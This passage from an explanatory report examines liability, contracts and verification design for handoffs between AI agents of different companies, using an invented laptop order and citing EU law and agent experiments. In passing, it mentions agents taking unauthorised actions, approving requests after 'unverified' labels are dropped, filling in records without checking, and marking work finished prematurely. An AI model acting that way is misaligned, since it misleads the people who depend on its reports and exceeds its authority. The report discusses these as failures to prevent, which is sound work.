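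If vendor B built its agent on another company's model and a defect in the model made the agent defective, both companies can be liable. It is less clear whether vendor A's assistant counts as a component of vendor B's agent. The directive's definition of a component includes items connected to a product, but a component maker is liable only if the connection was within the manufacturer's control, for example because the manufacturer consented to it. A court would have to decide whether vendor B, by opening an A2A address to the public, consents to a connection with every agent that contacts it.

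When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law, except that a manufacturer can't recover from a small firm that supplied faulty software if the manufacturer waived that right in their contract. A company owes the injured person the same amount even if an outsider also contributed to the damage, and no contract can limit that liability.

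A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard after a failure that involved four agents. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and presumes a defect if the company fails to do so.
- It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
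- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it will usually need good records to do so. This gives vendors a reason to keep logs they might otherwise prefer not to have.

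### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

*Article 25* of the EU's AI Act, on responsibilities along the value chain, sets duties that apply before a failure. The current text, published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a system, model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

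A company can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the employer used its purchasing agents to select job applicants, it could take on a provider's duties, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The original vendor would then have to tell the employer about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added these details in July. Such information and access would be useful in any handoff between vendors, but Article 25 doesn't require them for ordinary laptop purchases, which aren't a high-risk use.

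The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels research centre, observes that real value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. With A2A, for example, an agent may find another agent while it is already working, when nobody is available to sign an agreement. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that draft guidelines from the Commission extend the high-risk category to connected agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. If the final version keeps this, a vendor couldn't avoid the rules by dividing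 such work among several harmless-looking agents. But Article 25 still regulates what companies must tell each other and doesn't decide who compensates whom.

### Contracts that agents make

For the laptop order, contract law matters most. American law recognises contracts between programs. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

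The model law treats an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. If a human buyer exceeds their authority, the employer can sometimes escape the contract on the grounds that the seller had no good reason to believe the buyer was authorised. That argument is harder to make when the buyer is a program. An internal limit of 60,000 euros would probably not help an American employer whose electronic agent agreed to pay 67,200, unless the supplier knew or should have known about the limit.

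The model law also has a rule for errors that fits handoffs well. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can undo the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. The procedure can include an acknowledgement, so a read-back agreed by both companies could determine who bears the loss. Nobody seems to have tested this with language models.

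In 2024 the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting that limits when a company can rely on an action by another company's system. It can't do so if the other company couldn't reasonably have expected the action and it knew or should have known this. The rule would clearly apply to an order for 40,000 laptops from an office of 50 people, but a wrong model number would be a less obvious case. The rule is optional, and the model law binds companies only in countries that enact it.

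Courts and tribunals have decided few cases on this question. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the customer was a person, not an AI agent, but a supplier whose sales agent misstated a delivery date would find it hard to avoid the same principle.

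The closest case on two interacting programs is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a program run by B2C2, a trading company, sold coins for about 250 times their market price, and the exchange's software completed the purchases on behalf of other customers. Quoine reversed the trades, but the court held that it had no right to do so. Because a program cannot know anything, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew and believed when deciding whether the company had knowingly exploited a mistake.

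That approach suited a program that always does the same thing with the same input. It helps much less with a sales agent built on a language model, because no programmer chose the agent's reply. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided a dispute over a contract between two such agents.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was partly at fault, which is likely to be the main dispute in a chain of vendors.

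### Four ways to divide the loss

Because the law leaves so much open, companies that connect their agents should agree on how to divide losses. A rule encourages more care when more of the loss falls on a company that could prevent it. Suppose a check costs B and reduces the probability of a loss L by d. For the companies as a group, the check is worthwhile if B < dL, a comparison similar to the one the American judge Learned Hand used to define negligence in 1947. But a company that bears only a fraction s of the loss will pay for the check only if B < sdL.

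Suppose a wrong order costs 6,000 euros, and a check that costs 200 euros makes a wrong order 10 percentage points less likely. The check saves 600 euros per order on average, so it is worthwhile. But a company that bears only a quarter of the loss saves 150 euros, which is less than the check costs, so it has no financial reason to make the check.

The simplest rule is that whoever deployed the last agent to act bears the loss. This encourages a careful check just before money or goods change hands, and it requires only a record of which agent acted last. But liability then depends on irrelevant details, such as when the employer pays. If it pays after delivery, its payment agent acts last and the employer bears the loss. If it pays in advance, the sales agent acts last when it dispatches the laptops, and the supplier bears the loss for a wrong model number that it had no way of recognising.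 The rule also gives companies earlier in the chain little reason to be careful, even though errors are usually easiest to catch at the start.

If each sender guarantees its output instead, the cost falls closer to the source of the error. Vendor A would have a strong reason to make its assistant confirm model numbers. But a guarantee also gives receivers less reason to check, and senders may protect themselves by attaching a warning to every message. It is also unfair to the deployer of an agent that accurately passes on someone else's mistake, unless the deployer can recover the money from the previous sender. That requires a record, preferably signed, of what each agent received and sent. The rule also doesn't clearly settle who is responsible in the delivery date case, since neither company's statement was false by its own definitions.

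A vendor's guarantee may be worth little, because software companies commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. If vendor A's limit were 2,000 euros, the employer would still bear 4,000 of the 6,000 euro loss.

A third option is to make whoever assembled the chain answer for all of it. The assembler is often the only party that can test the agents together, and this rule gives it a reason to do so and to choose its vendors carefully. The rule also comes closest to creating a safety lead, because one party has the duty and at least some of the authority. It requires only a record of who connected which agents, when, and in which versions. The rule would be harsh on a small company that connected two products because both vendors assured it that they worked together.

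Responsibility is harder to assign when a chain runs between companies, because the chain may have no assembler. The employer connected its own three agents, but the procurement agent may have found the supplier's sales agent by itself. If one of Eon's customers adds an outside agent to Buzz, Eon and the customer could each reasonably say that the other assembled the chain.

Finally, each company could be liable for the whole loss, with the companies settling the shares among themselves, as EU product law provides for injured people. This is best for the victim, who doesn't have to prove which agent failed and still gets paid if one company is bankrupt. It is unfair to a careful company with plenty of money, which may have to pay for the others. If four companies split the loss equally, each has the weak incentive from the example above. Dividing it by fault restores the incentive but requires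 joint records and causal analysis, which are hard to obtain. The failure of shared responsibility among the sepsis programmers is another reason for caution, although an instruction to an agent is very different from a financial penalty for a company.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Under his test, different parties would bear the cost of different faults in the laptop order.

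| Fault | Who could probably prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| Wrong model number | Vendor A, or the employer by showing the order to the employee |
| Missing warning about the docking stations | The employer, by passing on the employee's own words |
| Missing approval | The employer, by making the order depend on the security department's record |
| "Delivered by Friday" | The supplier, by stating when the laptops will arrive |
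| Price without tax | Either side, by asking for or stating the total |

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes similar criteria for dividing duties under the Act, including control, foreseeability and benefit. By these criteria, the employer should answer for the chain it assembled, and the supplier for statements about matters that only it can know, such as its own delivery dates. Holding every party liable for the whole loss is better reserved for cases where individuals are harmed, because they can't test the agents or negotiate the contracts.

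This division leaves the employer with most of the risk in the laptop order. The employer can ask vendor A to raise its liability limit, but a vendor with thousands of customers will probably refuse to do that for just one. In that case, the employer should assume that it will have to pay for a wrong model number itself, and should pay to have the order checked before it goes out.

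## Checks and records for a safer handoff

An employer that expects to bear the loss from a wrong order has good reason to improve the handoff. For the laptop order, it has to decide what the assistant should pass on, what the procurement agent should check before it accepts the work, and what to agree with the supplier in advance. It can require its own agents to keep a detailed record, but it has to negotiate for anything it wants from the supplier's agents.

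### What counts as verification

Verification means comparing a claim with evidence that its sender didn't produce. For the laptop's model number, that evidence could be the employee's own words or a list of laptops that work with the docking stations.

Checking a message's format only confirms that each field contains the right type of entry, so a wrong model number passes if it belongs to a real laptop. Having a second agent review the assistant's request adds another judgement but no new evidence. If the reviewer finds the request sensible, two agents have accepted the model number, but no one has checked it against another source.

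The word "verified" in a message proves little by itself. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) told each agent in a chain to write a "verified summary" for the next one, but gave the agents no new evidence to verify it against.

### A record for the laptop order

The table shows a record that the assistant could send to the procurement agent. It combines remedies that researchers have mostly tested one at a time, and nobody has tested the full combination. The remedies may work less well together than separately, for example because a long record gives the receiver more to overlook.

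| Field | Entry for the laptop order |
|---|---|
| Original request | The employee's messages, word for word, including the remark about the docking stations |
| Work done and not done | Done: the assistant has chosen a model. Not done: nobody has requested approval, contacted a supplier or ordered anything |
| Binding condition | Do not order. Prerequisite: approval of this model. Authority: the security department. Fallback: request approval and ask for a reservation without commitment |
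| Facts and their sources | Quantity, 40: observed in the employee's message. Model number: inferred by the assistant. Fit with the docking stations: unchecked |
| Units and definitions | The limit of 60,000 euros includes tax. "Delivered" means that the laptops are in the office |
| Limits of authority | One order, up to 60,000 euros, valid until Friday. The procurement agent may not pass this authority on |
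| Fuller record | A link to the conversation and the assistant's log, which the supplier can't open |
| Owners of open items | Procurement agent: request approval today. Employee: confirm the model. IT manager: decide what to do if approval is late |

The software around the assistant should copy the employee's messages into the record, because a language model that retypes them may shorten or reword them. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents took fewer unauthorised actions when every step referred back to the original request.

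The binding condition begins with "do not order" because Sun and colleagues found in experiments that an explicit stop prevented far more forbidden actions than a statement of what was missing.

The limits on authority come from proposals, not experiments. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent trade up to 50,000 dollars within a fixed period and can revoke the permission before it expires. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds other limits, such as a cap on how many times agents may pass the authority on and a requirement that several people approve. If the laptop order stalled, an expiry date could stop the procurement agent from completing it months later, when nobody needs the laptops any more.

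Some fields have stronger evidence than others. "Argued only" means that someone has given reasons for including the field, but nobody has tested it in a handoff.

| Field | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | The sender's summary omits or changes a detail | Tested on agents |
| Work done and not done | The receiver repeats or forgets an action | Tested on agents, with mixed results, and on people as part of I-PASS |
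| Binding condition | A requirement turns into a remark | Tested on agents |
| Facts and their sources | Later agents treat a guess as a fact | Tested on agents |
| Units and definitions | Both sides use one term with different meanings | Argued only, though units helped software correct laboratory records |
| Limits of authority | The agent orders too much or too late | Argued only |
| Fuller record | Each new summary loses more | Tested on agents that received the record itself, not a link |
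| Owners of open items | Nobody does a task | Tested on people as part of I-PASS. For agents, one safety lead helped on one of two tasks |

### Labels that show where a fact came from

A fact is observed if the agent read it in a named source or got it from a tool, inferred if the agent worked it out, and unchecked if the agent neither looked it up nor had grounds to infer it. KC and Budathoki used a similar division in the structured notes they gave to coding agents. One part contained what the software had recorded, such as the changed files and the latest test result. The other contained the previous agent's account, including its remaining doubts and recommended next step.

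Cao and Dou tested how well such labels survive. They took claims labelled in a fact-checking dataset as neither supported nor contradicted, and passed each through five agents running on models from five developers. When the agents exchanged only text, 31 per cent of the claims kept their original meaning. When they also passed on each claim's support status, source, evidence and history, 96 per cent did. When all five agents ran on the same model, the figures were 63 and 97 per cent.

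This is unusually direct evidence about chains with mixed models, but the labels may not explain the whole result. The claim also had its own field, which an agent could copy, and Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of their record separately. One model, Mistral, returned the complete set of labels in only 65 per cent of cases. More importantly, a record that preserves claims this well would also preserve the wrong model number. The label "inferred" helps only if the procurement agent is instructed to check inferred facts before it spends money based on them.

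Models that rewrite a message can also lose its labels. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that ordinary summarising can drop the word "unverified" from a claim of authorisation, and that agents then tend to approve the request more often. Software should therefore carry the labels in separate fields that the models can't edit. Eon's DataContext extension works roughly this way. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it sends the query, definitions, sources, age of the data and confidence level alongside the answer.

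Labels also help when two sources disagree. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026), people stopped partway through a simulated task and wrote a report for a successor. Software compared each report with the computer's record of the task, recorded the source of every fact and marked contradictions. The resulting handovers contained about as much useful information as those from a language model that simply summarised both sources, and much less misinformation. The test covered only 13 unfinished tasks, and nobody used the handovers to continue the work.

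### Checks before the receiver accepts

The procurement agent's software should check the format of each message first, so that no agent or person spends time on a broken one. In one test by Chen and colleagues, an agent between the sender and receiver shortened the messages without trying to change their meaning. It damaged the structure of about one in six lists of requirements so badly that the format check rejected them.

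An empty field in a handoff form doesn't show whether the agent looked for the information. The form should accept "none" only if the agent names the source it checked, and should offer "unknown" as a separate answer so that an agent that doesn't know has a better option than guessing.

The procurement agent then reads the order back in its own words. It should ask the employee about the laptop model, since the assistant would just confirm its own mistake. A person is also more likely to notice the wrong laptop from its name, screen size and picture than from a model number.

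An agent that receives work should check any approval at its source. The procurement agent should look up the laptop's approval in the security department's own system when it accepts the work, and again immediately before it orders, because the approval may change in between. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a message format in which the receiving software classes every claim as proven, unproven or failed, and accepts as evidence only records that somebody other than the sending agent wrote. The assistant's statement that security has approved the laptop would therefore remain unproven.

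In a test with 712 deliberately false messages, Ghosh's software accepted ten. All ten relied on genuine records that were out of date, such as a test that a program had passed before somebody changed the code. An honest agent with an old record would cause the same error. Each check took about a thousandth of a second, so repeating it before the order adds almost no delay. The method requires both sides to trust whoever keeps the records. For its own approvals, the employer can more simply make the purchasing system refuse any order for a model without a current approval, whether or not the procurement agent checks.

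### Comparing the work with the original request

Chen and colleagues tested whether a program can compare a finished decision with what the user asked for. Their agents handled invented requests about computer access, payments and new suppliers. Each request mixed two mandatory requirements with preferences, background and a withdrawn draft. One agent read the request and wrote the handoff, two others proposed settings, and a fourth made the decision.

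In the simplest structured version, the handoff listed the requirements in named fields and nothing checked the decision. In another, the first agent copied each requirement word for word and added a condition that a program could test. The program discarded any quotation that wasn't in the request, tested the decision and gave the last agent one chance to correct it. If the correction failed, the system made no decision. A further version used named fields and had a language model check the decision. The table gives the results without an attacker, for 48 tasks with Qwen3-8B and 36 with each of the other models.

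| Model | Check | Correct decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Program | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Program | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Language model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b | None | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
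| gemma-4-12b | Program | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| gemma-4-12b | Language model | 91.7% | 5.6% | 2.8% |

Named fields alone helped little, since Qwen3-8B made wrong decisions in 62.5 per cent of tasks with free text and 56.2 per cent with named fields. The program helped this model a great deal, mainly by stopping bad decisions, but it barely increased the number of good ones. When the program and a language model checked the same 28 correct decisions, the program raised far fewer false alarms.

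The program seems to have made results slightly worse for the two models that already did well. Each model made wrong decisions on only three more tasks, which could be chance. But the first agent sometimes misread a requirement and the program then enforced the misreading, which could plausibly explain the increase. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a correct list of requirements, no wrong decision got through, so the quality of the list matters more than the strictness of the check.

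Chen and colleagues later tried a program that examined the list itself before anyone used it. One of its checks looked for words such as "must" in sentences of the request that the list didn't cover. Wrong decisions fell to zero for two models and to 2.8 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. The program also refused 46 per cent of requests with Qwen3-8B, 11 per cent with gpt-oss-20b and 22 per cent with gemma-4-12b, although many of these would have failed anyway. The share of correct decisions fell by at most about 8 percentage points. These results were close to a best case, because the program's word lists suited the sentence patterns in the invented requests.

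A program of this kind would probably miss the employee's remark that one laptop doesn't work with the docking stations, because the remark contains no word like "must". It therefore makes sense to show the employee the list of requirements before an agent acts on it. Chen and colleagues recommend such confirmation for irreversible actions but didn't test it.

### Refusing the work or asking a question

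The procurement agent needs a way to decline a handoff that fails a check. A2A already has suitable states, "rejected" and "input required", so the employer mainly has to decide when the agent should use each one. The agent should reject a broken message or an order outside its authority, and ask a specific question, such as "Does model X work with the docking stations?", when a fact is missing or doubtful.

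Each question also needs a deadline and a fallback. If the employee is away, the procurement agent can reserve stock but shouldn't treat silence as consent. The assistant should remain responsible for the order until the procurement agent explicitly accepts it. Nobody seems to have tested this rule with agents, but without it the assistant may mark the order as finished while the procurement agent is still waiting for an answer.

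### Before the order becomes binding

The employer and the supplier can agree that no order is binding until both agents have confirmed the same short list of terms. For the laptops, the list would include the model name and number, the quantity, the date of arrival at the office, the total with tax and the cancellation terms. Each side's software should calculate the date and total itself, because copied figures would match even if the companies disagreed about what they meant. Any later change should require a new confirmation.

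A cancellation period gives people time to notice errors the agents missed. Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but companies buying from each other have no such general right, so they have to write one into their contract. The supplier might allow the buyer to cancel for free within four hours, and after that to cancel until the carrier collects the goods if the buyer pays the supplier's costs.

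The period is useful only if somebody checks the order before it ends. Otherwise, the wrong model number would go unnoticed until delivery, so the employer's software should send the employee a description of the laptops as soon as the period begins.

Joint testing can find faults that neither vendor would see alone. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Eon had mismatched data formats between agents it deployed separately, and one fault appeared only when requests passed through the real gateway, the server that handles outside traffic, so tests with a stand-in would have missed it. The employer and the supplier could run invented orders through their real agents with payment and dispatch switched off. They should plant known faults, such as a missing approval or a price without tax, and record which agent stops each one. They would have to repeat the tests after either vendor changes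 its model, because an update can remove undocumented checks.

### Google DeepMind's alternative

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues focus more on the result than on the message. They propose that an agent delegate a task only if somebody can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent divides the task further until each part is checkable. They call this contract-first decomposition.

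Agents bid for parts of a task and negotiate terms before either side commits. An automated contract specifies how to verify the work, the penalties for a breach and the compensation for a cancellation. It holds the payment until the buyer's side approves the result, and the agent doing the work puts up a deposit that it can lose. The buyer's side has a fixed period to dispute the result, and a panel of people or agents settles disputes that software can't. An agent's permission for risky actions covers only the current task and ends when the task does. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, it has to check that part and include a signed report with its own result.

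Under this approach, the employer might buy one laptop first and try it at a desk with a docking station. That would reveal the incompatibility even if no message had mentioned it, which the handoff record can't do. But it would make delivery by Friday much less likely.

The design is less effective against a wrong specification. If the assistant chose the wrong laptop model, the supplier could still prove that it had delivered the 40 laptops ordered and collect payment. Penalties wouldn't prevent this, because the supplier did nothing wrong. With the original request in the handoff record, the procurement agent at least has a chance to notice the error before it writes the specification.

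Neither design has been tested as a whole, but the record would require companies to build less. It needs an agreed form and access to a few internal systems. Tomašev and colleagues' full design also needs marketplaces, automated contracts and a way to settle disputes, which would be excessive for a single laptop order but might suit a platform with thousands of unfamiliar sellers.

One of their smaller ideas, which could be added to the record immediately, is a field in A2A tasks that names the evidence required for completion, such as a signed test log. An agent unable to produce that evidence would have to decline the work at the start. For the laptops, the evidence could be a delivery receipt signed at the office. A collection receipt from the carrier wouldn't be enough, and asking for the signed delivery receipt would expose the disagreement over what "delivered" means.

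### When a check pays for itself

A check saves money when it catches a mistake early, and it costs money every time it runs or stops a correct order. It is worthwhile if

p × r × (L − l) > k + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the chance that the order is wrong and r is the share of wrong orders that the check catches. Correcting a mistake costs L after delivery and l before the order goes out. The check costs k and wrongly stops a share f of correct orders, and each false alarm costs F.

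In this invented example, 5 per cent of laptop orders are wrong, and an employee who checks each one catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. Correcting a mistake costs 20 euros if it is caught early and 6,000 euros if it is caught late. The employee's time costs 15 euros per order, and one correct order in ten leads to a needless query that costs 60 euros.

- Expected saving: 0.05 × 0.8 × 5,980 = 239.20 euros
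- Expected cost: 15 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 60 = 20.70 euros

The check is worthwhile, and would be even if only one order in 200 were wrong. For an order of printer paper that costs 40 euros to correct late, the expected saving is only 80 cents. Even a free automatic check would lose money on these orders if it raised as many false alarms, because the false alarms alone cost 5.70 euros per order.

The calculation depends heavily on r, which differs for each fault. Comparing the invoice with the order catches none of the wrong model numbers, so it saves nothing on that fault. The formula also assumes that the check never spoils a correct order, but the results for gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b cast some doubt on that.

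Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without giving figures. They propose a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip the elaborate procedure. But they also want mandatory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions, because competing vendors may otherwise leave out safety checks to offer lower prices.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

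Extra text is a fairly small drawback of these checks. With Qwen3-8B, the list of requirements and the program's check increased the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) by 22 per cent compared with named fields alone. With a language model as the checker, the increase was 52 per cent. Delay can matter more, because a person who takes a day to answer may cause the missed deadline that the check was meant to prevent. The employer can reduce the delay by running automatic checks immediately and asking a person only about commitments that are expensive to reverse.

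Confidentiality also adds work, because the procurement agent has to write a separate version of the record for the sales agent that omits the budget and the employee's messages. The employer's system could sign a statement that this order is within the agent's authority, without revealing the agent's spending limit. For more sensitive work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a trusted service that confirms progress without revealing the log. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation is correct without disclosing its data. These proofs would help little here because they can't show that 40 laptops have arrived.

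Reviewers can also miss the same errors as the sender, so before paying for another one, the employer should check whether that reviewer could look up anything the assistant didn't. If not, the money is probably better spent on access to the list of compatible laptops.

Agents and people may also fill in the record out of habit. A language model can complete every field whether or not it has checked anything, and a person who receives dozens of confirmation requests a day will start approving them unread. Tomašev and colleagues call the second problem alarm fatigue and recommend demanding more of people only when a task is critical or uncertain. The employer can measure both problems by occasionally inserting a fake order with a known gap and checking whether an agent or person stops it.

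The employer could avoid much of this work by using fewer agents. If one agent took the employee's request and found the supplier, the assistant wouldn't need to hand off to a procurement agent, and the remark about the docking stations would be more likely to reach the agent that places the order. The results on sequential tasks, where single agents did better than teams, support this option. Separate agents are still useful when they need different permissions, since an agent that can't make payments can't pay a wrong invoice. The employer would still have to hand off to the supplier's agent, because it can't replace that agent with its own.
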